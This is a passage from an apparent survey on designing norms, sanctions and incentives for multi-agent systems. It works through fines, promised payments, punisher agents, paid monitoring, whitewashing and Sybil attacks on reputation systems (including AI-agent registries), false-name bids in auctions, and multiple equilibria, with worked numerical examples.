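If an agent gains 10 from a violation and is caught with probability 0.2, mistakenly fining compliant agents 5% of the time raises the sanction needed from 50 to about 67. If the designer fines compliant agents as often as violators, no sanction works, because an agent's expected fine is the same whether or not it complies. Grossi and colleagues likewise say that norms stop motivating agents if the system punishes without reason.

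Raising the fine to make up for mistakes also increases the losses of agents that comply. At a fine of 67, an agent that always complies loses about 3.3 on average each time it faces the choice. If the rules were worth only 3 to it, the rule set would be self-enforcing but no longer individually rational, and an agent free to stay out would do so. The agent that looks only at its worst case violates at any level of fine, because its worst loss is the full fine if it complies and the full fine minus the gain of 10 if it violates.

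### Sanctions as changes to the state of the system

The deterrence condition covers a single decision by a single agent. When a system keeps running, a sanction can also change what an agent can do next and how the others respond. *Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design* (Bulling and Dastani, 2011) combines rules, sanctions and equilibrium in one model, and *Norm-based mechanism design* (Bulling and Dastani, 2016) develops it further. Mechanism design is the part of game theory that studies how to write the rules of an interaction so that self-interested players produce a result the designer wants.

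The model is a concurrent game structure. Like the graph of Ågotnes and colleagues, it consists of states joined by arrows, but all the agents act at once and their combined actions determine the next state. Each state is a list of facts, such as that a car is in a parking space and its driver has not paid. Each combination of actions has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the agents can carry it out, and effects, the facts it changes.

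A designer adds rules and sanctions to the model as follows:

1. Write "counts-as" rules, which label certain facts as violations. A parked car whose driver hasn't paid counts as a parking violation.
2. Write sanction rules, which attach a consequence to each label. A parking violation leads to a fine of 50 euros.
3. Apply the counts-as rules to every state until no new violation follows, and then add the sanctions to the facts of that state.
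4. Work out again which actions are possible, given the altered facts.

The last step can both remove arrows from the graph and add new ones. If the sanction were a wheel clamp, the driver could no longer drive off but could now pay for the clamp's release. In the model of Ågotnes and colleagues, rules only delete arrows, so an agent whose goals are all universal never loses by complying. That guarantee no longer holds once sanctions can create new possibilities or change the facts agents care about.

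Regimentation is the limiting case, in which a forbidden action has no effect. In the programming frameworks that Alechina and colleagues survey, a designer marks some rules with a special violation label, and the environment discards the effects of any action that would break those rules.

Bulling and Dastani's own worked example ends up as regimentation. Two agents repeatedly show heads or tails at the same moment, and the designer wants them never to show different sides. In one of the cases they consider, both agents achieve their goals, worth 1 to each, only by showing different sides:

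| | Agent 2 shows heads | Agent 2 shows tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent 1 shows heads** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Agent 1 shows tails** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Both original equilibria are mismatches. The designer labels the state that follows a mismatch as a violation, and the sanction deletes one of the two facts that define that state. No action can then produce the state as originally specified, so the agents can't carry out a mismatch. The model assigns a payoff of −1 to plans that agents can't carry out, so both 1, 1 cells become −1, −1. The only equilibria left are the two in which the sides match, as the designer wanted, but each agent's payoff falls from 1 to 0.

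A fine that leaves the action possible works through the agents' preferences. Bulling and Dastani give each agent a ranked list of goals, and its payoff is the number of the highest goal it achieves, as in the model of Ågotnes and colleagues. But they write the goals in linear temporal logic, which describes a single sequence of states. Every agent fixes a plan that gives one action for each state, so the plans together produce one sequence. This removes an oddity of the earlier model, in which an agent's utility depended on what the agent itself might do later.

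A driver might value parking at 2 if they neither pay nor get fined, parking at 1 if they pay and avoid a fine, and every other outcome at 0. Without the sanction rule, the driver parks without paying and gets 2. With the rule, parking without paying always brings a fine and is worth 0, so the driver pays and gets 1. If the driver's preferences didn't mention fines, the sanction would change nothing, and Bulling and Dastani propose representing agents that are insensitive to norms this way. The model doesn't account for low detection rates, because it assumes that every violation is detected and every sanction is imposed.

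The designer does not need to know the agents' preferences exactly. It lists the preferences they might have and the behaviour it wants in each case. A set of norms and sanctions achieves full implementation if, for each listed possibility, every Nash equilibrium produces the desired behaviour. This is much stricter than requiring a rule set to be self-enforcing, which only means that universal compliance is one of the equilibria. The definition has a loophole, because norms also satisfy it if their sanctions leave the game with no equilibrium, and so with none in which the agents misbehave.

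Bulling and Dastani's stricter condition is harder to check. A program can check that a rule set is self-enforcing by examining one combination of choices, the one in which everyone complies. To check the stricter condition, it must show that for every combination of plans that leads to bad behaviour, there is an agent that would gain by switching. Bulling and Dastani prove that this problem is Π₂ᵖ-complete, which is one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. Each level adds another alternation between "for every" and "there is". A program that could solve any NP problem instantly could handle the "there is" part, but it would still have to go through all the combinations.

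Deciding whether any suitable set of norms and sanctions exists is Σ₃ᵖ-complete. This is one level higher because the problem has another "there is" in front: there is a set of norms such that, for every bad combination, there is an agent that would switch. Finding a self-enforcing rule set in the model of Ågotnes and colleagues was NP-complete. Bulling and Dastani say their results are in line with those for related problems.

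A positive answer may depend on sanctions that no real authority could impose, because a sanction in the model can change any fact, including the facts agents want to be true. Bulling and Dastani acknowledge that this lets the designer steer agents in almost any way. They suggest listing the facts a real authority could alter and restricting sanctions to those.

Some agents may also value a goal so highly that no fine would deter them. Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge (2023), in *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games*, study a designer who taxes actions in a similar game. Their agents care first about achieving a goal and only then about keeping costs down. A tax can make such an agent choose a different way to reach its goal, but if the only way requires a forbidden action, the agent takes that action and pays the tax. The deterrence condition assumes that a large enough fine can outweigh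 any gain, which is false for these agents.

### Promises that never fall due

Fines require authority over the agents. Someone without it, such as a network manager who can't change the protocol, may still be able to offer money. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004), in *K-Implementation*, consider an outsider who can only promise payments that depend on what the agents do, and can't ban actions, alter the game or make anyone pay. If the promises work, the outsider may never have to pay.

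In their example two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent alone on the fast one gets 6 and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4. If both choose the same provider, its speed halves. The outsider wants them to choose different providers, and promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast one and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one:

| | Agent 2 uses fast | Agent 2 uses slow |
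| --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent 1 uses fast** | 3 + 10, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **Agent 1 uses slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 2 + 10 |

Agent 1 now does better with the fast provider whatever agent 2 does (13 against 4, or 6 against 2). Agent 2 does better with the slow provider (4 against 3, or 12 against 6). They end up in the top right cell, where no payment is due.

Before the promises, that cell was already an equilibrium, but so was the opposite one, and two agents that both hoped for the fast provider could end up with 3 each. The promises remove the need to guess by making each agent's choice in that cell best whatever the other does, not just when the other plays its part. The outsider therefore has to assume only that agents avoid dominated choices. A choice is dominated if another option never does worse and sometimes does better.

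Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that this works at no cost exactly when the desired outcome is a Nash equilibrium of the original game. In general, the price of securing an outcome z is

k(z) = the sum, over all agents, of the most each could gain by deviating alone from z.

For a self-enforcing rule set, every term is zero. For the two TCP users, each gains 1 by switching to the defective version when the other runs the correct one, so the price is 2. The outsider pays each user 1 when both run the correct version, and promises somewhat more than 1 to a user who runs it alone. Because both users then comply, the outsider never pays the larger amount, but it pays the 2 every time, and with a million users in the same position it would pay a million. A reliable fine of just over 1 would produce the same behaviour, and nobody would incur it. So where compliance isn't already an equilibrium,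 a designer with the power to fine will usually find fines cheaper than rewards.

The formula makes the price of a single outcome easy to calculate. But if the outsider would accept any of several outcomes, finding the cheapest set of promises is NP-hard, even with two agents.

A free promise has to be credible. The outsider must be able to observe what the agents chose, and the agents must believe that the money would arrive. In the example, agent 2 needs an expected payment of at least 4, so a promise of 10 works if agent 2 thinks there is at least a 40% chance of receiving it. An outsider that doesn't have 10 might struggle to convince anyone, even though it never expects to pay. One way to make the promise credible is to lock the money in a blockchain program that pays out automatically, provided that the program can observe the outcome. *Game Implementation* (2022), a later analysis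 of the same problem that considers blockchain systems, asks which payment promises would get independent actors to behave as a designer wants.

Large promises also encourage collusion. If both agents use the fast provider, they receive 16 between them, including the 10 from the outsider, compared with 10 in the intended outcome. Agent 1 could pay agent 2 to join it there, and an owner who controlled both agents wouldn't need to negotiate. Promises of 2 and 5 instead of 10 and 10 would remove this incentive, because the agents would get at most 9 together by choosing the same provider. Each would still do best by choosing as intended, but with a promise of only 5, agent 2 would have to be at least 80% sure of being paid.

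The intended outcome also favours agent 1, which always gets the fast provider. Choosing who gets it at random would be fairer, but the outsider sees only the agents' choices, not how they made them. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that a device that coordinates the agents' random choices solves this problem, again at no cost, if following the device is an equilibrium.

When an agent has private information, promised payments of any size can fail to influence its choice as intended. In another of their examples, an agent learns which of two situations it is in, but the outsider does not. The outsider wants the agent to choose U in the first situation and D in the second. If the other agent makes one particular choice, U pays 7 less than D in the first situation and 1 more in the second. Because the outsider can't tell the situations apart, it must promise the same amounts in both. The promised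 payment for U would have to be at least 7 more than the payment for D to work in the first situation and at least 1 less to work in the second, so no promise works in both.

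## Enforcement by other agents, and the effect of false identities

Fines and promised payments require an outside party to monitor the agents and handle the money. Many systems have no such party. The agents can still discipline one another, mostly by refusing good terms to an agent that has cheated, but they have to recognise that agent when they meet it again.

### Repeated dealings

Suppose the two agents with one resource play the same game repeatedly. Each gets 2 in every round in which both comply with the fair rule set, and an agent that cheats while the other complies gets 3. Once an agent notices that the other has cheated, it stops complying for good, and both get 0 in every later round. These numbers now have to be amounts that an agent can add up, whereas earlier they only ranked outcomes.

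The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures an agent's patience. A payoff of 1 in the next round is worth δ now, and one in the round after that is worth δ². The discount factor can also stand for the probability of another round after the current one, in which case the agents expect to play 1/(1 − δ) rounds in total.

An agent that always complies gets 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, which adds up to 2/(1 − δ). Let q be the probability that the other agent notices an act of cheating. An agent that cheats in every round gets 3 now and, with probability 1 − q, faces the same situation in the next round. The value V of cheating therefore satisfies

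V = 3 + δ(1 − q)V, which gives V = 3 / (1 − δ(1 − q)).

Complying is a best response when 2/(1 − δ) is at least V, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1/(1 + 2q).

An agent that considers cheating only once arrives at the same condition.

| Chance of noticing (q) | Lowest discount factor | Expected number of rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 6 |

In the formula, 1 is the gain from cheating and 2 is what an agent loses per round after a breakdown. The two TCP users have the same gain and loss. For a gain g and a loss L, the threshold is g/(g + qL). Like a fine, the threat of a breakdown can make up for poor detection. But the designer cannot raise an agent's patience at will, and an agent that is about to leave gives no weight to future rounds.

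A threat deters only if the agent making it would carry it out. In the resource example it would, because an agent whose partner has stopped complying gets 0 whether it complies or not. A TCP user has a stronger reason to carry out the threat, since its payoff against a defective version is −4 if it runs the correct version and −3 if it runs the defective one. But suppose that punishing meant blocking the other agent's access, and that this reduced the punisher's payoff by 1 per round. The punisher would prefer not to punish, and the threat would not deter a cheat that foresaw this. Everyone complying could still be a Nash equilibrium, because a Nash equilibrium doesn't require punishing to be a best response once a violation has happened. Game theorists therefore often require each agent's plan to be a best response at every point the game might reach, including those reached only if someone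 cheats.

Even a threat that passes this test can be hard to believe. After a breakdown, both agents would get 2 instead of 0 by starting again, so a cheat may expect to persuade its victim to do so.

### Agents built to punish

In a large system an agent may never meet the same partner twice, so the threat of retaliation by one victim is a weak deterrent. *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1996) considers a designer who controls some of the agents but not the rest. Its example is a warehouse in which every robot must put tools back after using them. The rule works well until a new company, under pressure to perform, sends in a robot that saves time by leaving tools where it last used them.

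The proposed solution is to program some of the designer's own agents to punish violators, and to let all the agents know this. Because the punishers are programmed to punish, doing so doesn't have to be a best response for them. If the threat deters every violation, they never have to carry it out.

In the model, the system repeatedly draws two agents at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both obey the law. A violator gets 10 against an agent that obeys, which is 8 more than the law would give it. Against a punisher, which responds to a known violator with the forbidden action, it gets −5, which is 7 less. Violating is therefore unprofitable only if punishers outnumber the other law-abiding agents by more than 8 to 7. More generally, the share of punishers among the agents that a violator might meet must exceed

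gain / (gain + loss).

Here that share is 8/15, or about 53%, so if a violator is among a hundred other agents, at least 54 of them would have to be punishers. That is a demanding requirement for a designer who chose this method because most of the agents might be beyond their control. A harsher punishment reduces the number. If a violator lost 72 instead of 7 by meeting a punisher, slightly more than one in ten of the other agents would have to be punishers. With the payoffs of 2, 3 and 0 from the resource example, the share is a third.

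How harsh a punishment can be depends on the game. Brafman and Tennenholtz show that a punisher does the most damage by playing as if its only aim were to minimise the violator's payoff. In some games, the violator can still guarantee itself as much as it would get by obeying the law, so no number of punishers is enough to deter it.

The designer can also choose a law that is less tempting to break. In a second example, two agents get 0 each if both take the first action and −5 each if both take the second. If they differ, the one taking the second action gets 10 and the other gets −10. Their highest possible total is 0, which they reach unless both take the second action. Under a law that tells both to take the first action, punishers must make up more than two-thirds of the population. If the law instead assigns a different action to each role, and chance decides who gets which role, the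 required share falls to a third. The agents do equally well on average under both laws, but under the second, the agent in the favoured role already gets 10 and can't gain by cheating.

All this assumes that the punishers see or hear about every violation, that they never break down, and that the other agents understand the threat. An agent that learns by trial and error responds only to the payoffs it has received. Brafman and Tennenholtz also study how a controlled agent could teach such a learner, and find that this is impossible if the lowest payoff from the wrong action is higher than the highest payoff from the right one.

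### Paying agents to watch

Somebody also has to look for violations, which takes effort. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) describes a system in which the agents do this themselves. They post content to a website whose rules forbid, for example, abusive comments. The operator could pay for monitoring out of fines, but an agent can avoid a fine by leaving and rejoining under another name. The system therefore uses its own currency. An agent spends one token to post and earns tokens by finding a bad post, which the system then discards. Tokens have no other use, so agents check posts in order to publish their own.

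In the simpler version, agents break the rules only by accident. If a fraction b of posts is bad, a monitor earns 1/b tokens for each bad post it finds. If one post in five is bad, for instance, the monitor earns five tokens for each, so checking a post earns one token on average, which is also the price of posting. Agents volunteer to monitor whenever their stock of tokens falls below some threshold. Alechina and colleagues prove that if there are enough agents and they are patient enough, this is an approximate equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain more than a negligible amount by changing its strategy. They also prove that the monitors catch every bad post. In their simulations, the circulation of tokens was stable with 1,000 agents.

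Perfect enforcement is impossible if agents break the rules on purpose. If monitors caught every violation, no agent would attempt one, so monitors would find nothing and earn nothing. They would then save effort by approving posts without reading them, and agents would benefit from breaking the rules.

The system can make violations as rare as the designer likes. Suppose a good post is worth 1 to its author and a bad one is worth 2 if it gets through. The system has a monitor check half of all posts, chosen after submission. A bad post is then worth 1 on average, the same as a good one, so authors have no reason to prefer either. If the designer can tolerate 1% bad posts, monitors earn 100 tokens for each one they find, and the system checks more often when the rate rises above 1% and less often when it falls below. Alechina and colleagues call it perverse that the system has to encourage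 a few violations, but without them no monitor would keep checking. The equilibrium is also delicate, because authors have no positive reason to break the rules exactly 1% of the time.

### Norms that survive a small group of deviators

A Nash equilibrium covers only one agent deviating alone, but in a large population several may try something different at once, and others may copy them if it works. Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, look for rules that withstand this, using the concept of evolutionary stability from biology. A norm is evolutionarily stable if, when nearly everyone follows it, no agent does better by switching to an alternative. If an agent would do equally well by switching, then in a group that had all switched, an agent keeping to the original norm must do better than the others.

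One test of the idea uses simulated cars that meet at a junction. A car gets 1 if it drives on safely, 0.7 if it stops and 0 if it crashes. Suppose half the cars never give way and the other half give way to the right. Averaged over approaches from the left and the right, never giving way scores 0.25 and giving way to the right scores 0.6, so the average across all cars is 0.425. Cars copy whatever does better than average, so in the next generation about 59% give way to the right.

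Giving way to the right is stable once it is established. If all cars give way to the right, each stops in half of its encounters and gets an average payoff of 0.85. A car among them that gives way to the left averages only 0.35, because it either stops needlessly or crashes. Cars that give way to the left would do better than the rest only if they made up more than half the population. Giving way to the left is equally stable, and the cars settled on each convention in about half of 1,000 simulations.

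Traffic conventions are an easy case because a driver who breaks one risks a crash. The test is harder to pass when agents gain from cheating unless somebody punishes them. Suppose a few agents that comply but never punish join a population in which every agent complies and punishes cheats. As long as nobody cheats, the two kinds behave identically and do equally well, so neither part of the definition keeps the newcomers out. If watching for cheats lowers an agent's payoff even slightly, the agents that don't watch do strictly better and spread, and cheating eventually becomes profitable again. This is another reason to pay the monitors or to hardwire the punishers.

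Punishment also has to follow the agent that deserves it. Feldman and Chuang find in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms* that strategies become less evolutionarily stable when users can discard an identity with a bad record and take a new one, a practice they call whitewashing.

### Coming back under a new name

An agent that can return under a new name at a cost of c will never accept a sanction larger than c. The condition for a fine to deter a single violation, p × s ≥ g, therefore becomes

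p × min(s, c) ≥ g.

The cost c covers everything the agent gives up with its old name, including any deposit or good reputation. In the earlier example, an agent gained 10 from a violation, the designer detected one violation in five, and a fine of 50 was enough. If a new identity costs 3, the expected penalty for a violation is 0.6, whether the fine is 50 or 50,000.

The threat of a breakdown is limited in the same way. At a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that loses 2 per round forever has a total discounted loss of 20. If the agent can take a new identity for 3, and its partner gives strangers a fresh start, cheating puts only 3 at risk. If new identities are free, complying is not a best response, however patient the agent is.

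Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, work out how much cooperation is possible when users can change their names for free. In each period of their model, a site pairs its users at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Some users leave after each period and new ones replace them. Everyone can see what each name has done, but not who is using it.

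If users can't change names, a mild rule is enough to sustain cooperation: users defect against anyone who broke the rule in the previous period and cooperate with everyone else, including newcomers. If users can change names, a user can cheat, take a new name and get the same cooperation as any newcomer.

Users can punish a defector they can't identify by punishing everybody. If all users defect forever after a single defection, nobody wants to be the first. But one vandal or one wrong keystroke then ends all cooperation. Among 1,000 users who each slip on average once in 1,000 moves, somebody slips in about 63% of periods. A version that forgives after a while also fails in a large population, because somebody soon slips again.

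A rule that does work is for newcomers to cooperate with established users, even though those users sometimes defect against them. In a large population with slow turnover, the established users have to defect about half the time. A newcomer then loses 2 with probability one-half, or 1 on average. This equals what a user gains by cheating once, so no one benefits from cheating and starting again under a new name.

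The dues penalize newcomers who have done nothing wrong. If users stay for ten periods on average, total payoffs are about 5% lower than under full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that in large populations where users sometimes make mistakes, no equilibrium does noticeably better. Established users must always do enough better than newcomers that they don't gain by cheating and returning under a new identity. Letting them take from newcomers is the least wasteful way to create that difference.

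### Many names at once

An agent can also use several identities at the same time, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, asks whether the members of a network can tell, without a central authority, that two identities belong to different parties. The only direct test is to set a task that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time it takes to solve one. This has two weaknesses:

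- A party with a hundred times the computing power of the weakest legitimate member can pass as a hundred members.
- The tester must test all identities at the same moment. Otherwise one party can pass the test again and again under different names.

Members could instead accept anyone for whom enough existing members, say ten, vouch, but ten colluding members could then admit any number of false identities. Even one weak attacker can exploit vouching if honest members don't all test identities at the same time. Among 1,000 honest members, it can present a different identity to each group of ten and have all 100 accepted. Douceur concludes that only a central authority can prevent such attacks in a large system, because preventing them without one would require all parties to have nearly equal resources and coordinate their tests perfectly.

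Creating extra identities takes software agents almost no effort. Reid and colleagues report that researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 people. That is nearly 90 agents per person, though one person can have honest reasons to run several. Giving newcomers little influence does not solve the problem by itself. If each new identity has a hundredth of a vote, an attacker needs 100 of them for a full vote. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which proposes rules for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, notes that a program can create thousands of identities and recommends limiting the rate of registration as well.

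False identities especially undermine punishment by reputation, because an agent can use some of them to praise the others. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in ERC-8004, an open standard that lets anyone register an AI agent on a blockchain and lets others rate it. More than 170,000 registrations were made on three blockchains between its launch in January 2026 and mid-May, and most were placeholders with no working service. The rules forbid owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can do so from another account.

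| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged as coordinated false identities | Rated agents left with no valid rating once their reviews are removed | Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 15.8% | 5.5 cents |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 77.9% | 0.42 cents |
| Base | 90.6% | 86.8% | 0.27 cents |

The last column is roughly the value of c in this system. If an agent can replace a ruined reputation for a few cents, it risks only that amount by cheating.

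A better way of calculating reputations can raise that cost. According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that no reputation system is safe from false identities if it is "symmetric", meaning that scores depend only on the pattern of ratings and not on whose ratings they are. An attacker can use false identities to copy the pattern around a respected member. Some asymmetric systems are safe, for instance because they count only ratings that lead back to members the enquirer already trusts.

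*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to payments between AI agents. It rates a seller by how much money has flowed to it from the buyer's own trusted network, directly or through a chain of shared customers and sellers. Using records of 66 million payments worth $6.1 million, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues simulated attackers trying to manipulate the ratings that 813 buyers would see. Manipulating them cost 20% of those buyers' total spending and was about 23 times harder than with a standard method that recommends sellers used by similar buyers. That is much more than a few cents, but an attacker would still pay it if the gain were large enough.

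### One bidder posing as two

False identities can also defeat rules that involve no punishment. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction is a standard example of rules that make honesty a dominant strategy. Bidders say how much each item or combination of items is worth to them. The auctioneer gives the items to whoever values them most, and charges each winner the loss its presence causes the other bidders. A bidder's own bid affects whether it wins, but not the price it pays, so it has no reason to lie.

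This assumes that each bidder uses only one name. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002) showed in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* that a bidder with two names can sometimes do better by splitting its bid between them. Suppose an auction sells two items. Agent A values the pair at 10 and agent B values it at 8, and neither has any use for a single item. If both bid honestly, A wins and pays 8, the value B would have gained if A had not taken part.

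Now suppose B enters as two bidders, B1 and B2, and each offers 10 for one of the items:

1. The auctioneer compares A's bid of 10 for the pair with the 20 that B1 and B2 offer together, and gives them one item each.
2. To work out B1's price, it asks what the others could have had without B1. The best they could do is 10, either by giving both items to A or by giving one item to B2.
3. With B1 present, the others still get 10, because B2 wins its item. B1 has apparently cost them nothing, so it pays nothing.
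4. The same reasoning applies to B2.

B gets both items for nothing, so the seller receives 0 instead of 8, and the items go to the agent that values them less. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, give a similar example in which the false bidders offer less and pay a small amount. The paper also describes a bidder who places a winning bid under a second name to displace a rival, then abandons that name without paying.

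Splitting a bid across false identities helps a bidder only when items are worth more together than apart. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* proves that splitting gains nothing if each extra item adds less value than the last to the other bidders as a group. But people mostly use combinatorial auctions to sell items that are worth more together.

### What the remedies cost

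The simplest remedy is to charge for identities. An entry fee replaces newcomers' dues, so they can count on fair treatment from the start. But the right amount is hard to set. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, rich users care a hundred times less about money than poor ones. Cheating once is worth 1 to every user, so the fee must be at least 100 to deter the rich. A poor user who expects to gain 10 from taking part will then stay away, and a fee low enough to admit that user would not stop the rich from cheating. Alechina and colleagues require work instead of a fee. A new agent starts without tokens and usually has to check other agents' posts before it can publish anything.

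Checking identities avoids this problem but requires somebody whom all parties trust. Participants can still be anonymous. Friedman and Resnick describe an authority that gives each person one permanent pseudonym per community, using a cryptographic method that works like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The authority checks who is asking and signs, but never sees the pseudonym inside. Users can still join under an ordinary pseudonym, but others will refuse to cooperate with them, so everybody uses the permanent one. Newcomers then owe no dues, so nobody is too poor to join. The scheme still relies on the authority to tell people apart. Puzzles that only humans can solve, another common barrier to mass registration, don't help when the legitimate participants are programs.

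A designer may not have to verify every agent's identity. In *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, Conitzer proposes looking at the bids first and verifying only the bidders whose bids a single party could have profited from submitting under several identities. In the auction above, the auctioneer would ask B1 and B2 to prove that they are different parties, and discard bids if they couldn't.

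The remaining option is to let agents use many names but write "false-name-proof" rules, under which they gain nothing by doing so. For example, the auctioneer could always sell the two items as a single lot to the highest bidder, at the second-highest price. But if one agent would pay 8 for the pair and two others would pay 7 for one item each, the first agent wins the pair, for a total value of 8, when giving one item to each of the others would have produced 14. Yokoo and colleagues prove that no false-name-proof auction always gives the items to those who value them most, so some loss of this kind is unavoidable. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, 2019) cites a result that, under reasonable conditions, any such auction of m items may achieve as little as 2/(m + 1) of the best possible value, which is a fifth for nine items.

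False identities do even more damage to voting. Conitzer and Yokoo report that the best false-name-proof rule for choosing between two options is to adopt an option if everyone votes for it and otherwise to toss a coin. Under this rule, if 100 agents voted to expel a cheat and only the cheat voted against, the cheat would have an even chance of staying.

Gafni and colleagues ask instead whether the ordinary VCG auction is still vulnerable to false identities when bidders don't know what their rivals want. Suppose B values a pair of items at 8, and its only rival wants just one item, either one, and would pay 6 for it. If B bids honestly, it wins the pair for 6. If it poses as two bidders and wins both items, it pays 6 for each, or 12 in total, which is more than the pair is worth to it. For two bidders and two identical items, Gafni and colleagues prove that honest bidding under one name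 is an equilibrium if each bidder has at least a two-thirds probability of wanting only one item, however the bidders' values are distributed. With three or more bidders, no such threshold works for every distribution.

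## Several equilibria under the same rules

A self-enforcing rule set gives each agent a reason to comply if it expects the others to comply, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to expect that they will. Everyone ignoring the same rules may also be an equilibrium, and agents in that equilibrium have no incentive to start complying.

### When ignoring the rules is an equilibrium too

Suppose two agents can either follow the rules of a joint project or ignore them and work alone:

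| | Agent 2 complies | Agent 2 ignores the rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent 1 complies** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent 1 ignores the rules** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If each agent would get 3 without rules, this rule set passes both tests from *Normative System Games*. It is individually rational, because each agent gets 4 when both comply, which is more than 3. It is also self-enforcing, because an agent whose partner complies gets 4 by complying and 3 by ignoring the rules. But an agent whose partner ignores the rules gets 0 by complying and 3 by ignoring them, so it is also an equilibrium for both to ignore the rules.

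Let p be the probability that the other agent complies. Complying is worth 4p on average and ignoring the rules is worth 3, so complying is a best response when

p ≥ 3/4.

An agent that thinks its partner is equally likely to comply or ignore the rules will ignore them, even though both agents would be better off if both complied. If the project needed ten other agents who decided independently, each would have to be about 97% likely to comply for compliance to be the best response.

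The threshold also applies to a large population whose members are paired at random and respond to the previous round's compliance rate. If 80% complied, complying is worth 3.2 and everyone complies in the next round. If 70% complied, it is worth only 2.8 and everyone stops.

The deterrence condition for fines does not rule out the bad equilibrium, because it compares the expected fine with an agent's gain from a violation while everyone else complies. Here that gain is −1, so the condition holds without any fine. Removing that equilibrium takes an expected fine of more than 3, the amount an agent gains by ignoring the rules when its partner does too. The fine itself must therefore exceed 3 if detection is certain, or 15 if the designer detects one violation in five. A smaller fine still helps. If detection is certain, a fine of s lowers the threshold to (3 − s)/4, so a fine of 1 reduces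 it from three-quarters to one-half.

A promise can achieve the same result more cheaply. Suppose an outsider promises to pay agent 1 slightly more than 3 if it complies and agent 2 does not. Agent 1 then does better by complying whatever agent 2 does, and agent 2's best response is to comply too. Both complying is now the only equilibrium, and the outsider pays nothing, as with the free promises Monderer and Tennenholtz studied. But agent 2 will comply only if it is at least 75% sure that agent 1 believes the promise.

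Repeating the interaction doesn't remove the problem. If the two agents with one resource both ignore the fair rule set in every round, neither gains by complying alone, no matter how patient they are.

### Some equilibrium or every equilibrium

A designer can therefore aim at two targets. NE(G) denotes the set of Nash equilibria of a game G, and φ denotes the objective.

- **Some equilibrium:** at least one member of NE(G) produces behaviour that satisfies φ.
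- **Every equilibrium:** NE(G) is not empty, and every member of it produces behaviour that satisfies φ.

A self-enforcing rule set meets the some-equilibrium target if the objective holds when everyone complies. The joint project meets this target but not the every-equilibrium target. The two targets are also known as weak and strong implementation, respectively, and the every-equilibrium target is a form of full implementation. It requires that an equilibrium exist, which closes the loophole in Bulling and Dastani's definition.

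### Switching actions off

Perelli (2019), in *Enforcing Equilibria in Multi-Agent Systems*, considers a designer who can make actions unavailable while the system runs. Here, a norm is a program that reads the current state, keeps a record of earlier states, and outputs the actions to disable for the next step. This is regimentation, so agents cannot violate the norm, but it is uncertain how they will use their remaining actions. Perelli calls the search for a suitable norm "normative synthesis".

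In Perelli's example, two agents exchange files through a server. At each step, each agent decides whether to upload a piece of its own file, and the other downloads that piece one step later. Each agent wants to keep receiving pieces forever. The designer wants to avoid overloading the server, which happens if both download at once. Without a norm, the equilibria include the following:

- Both agents upload at every step. They get what they want, but they overload the server.
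- They take turns. They get what they want and the server copes.
- Neither ever uploads. The server is safe and neither agent gets anything, but an agent cannot change that by uploading its own file.

The some-equilibrium target needs no norm here, because taking turns is already an equilibrium. For the every-equilibrium target, Perelli's norm stops agent 1 from uploading at odd steps and agent 2 from uploading at even steps, which makes overload impossible. However, it is still an equilibrium for neither agent to upload, so the norm doesn't ensure that anyone receives a file. A designer who also wanted the files to arrive would have to disable the option of not uploading.

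Taken far enough, this approach leaves no role for incentives, because a designer who can switch off any action at any time can leave each agent exactly one action per step. The only possible behaviour is then trivially an equilibrium. Perelli proves that such a designer can secure any objective that the agents could achieve together. Two further versions account for the resources needed to switch actions off. In one, the designer pays once for each action that it makes possible to switch off, and looks for the cheapest set of such actions. In the other, switching off an action uses energy from a battery that recharges at a fixed rate, and the norm must never drain the battery.

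If the designer can switch off only certain actions, finding a norm for the some-equilibrium target is 2EXPTIME-complete. The worst-case time grows roughly like 2^(2^n), where n is the size of the problem. That is 256 steps for n = 3 and about 18 quintillion for n = 6. Such problems provably have no fast solution, even if P equals NP. For the every-equilibrium target, Perelli's method can take triply exponential time. Under Perelli's definition, a norm that leaves no equilibrium would also meet this target.

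### Rewards on a budget

A designer who cannot switch actions off may still be able to reward agents for better choices. *Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2019) gives the designer a fixed budget for rewards, each paid to a particular agent in a particular state. The agents maximise their average payoff per step over an endless run. Unlike in ordinary mechanism design, the designer must take the existing game as given and can only add to its payoffs.

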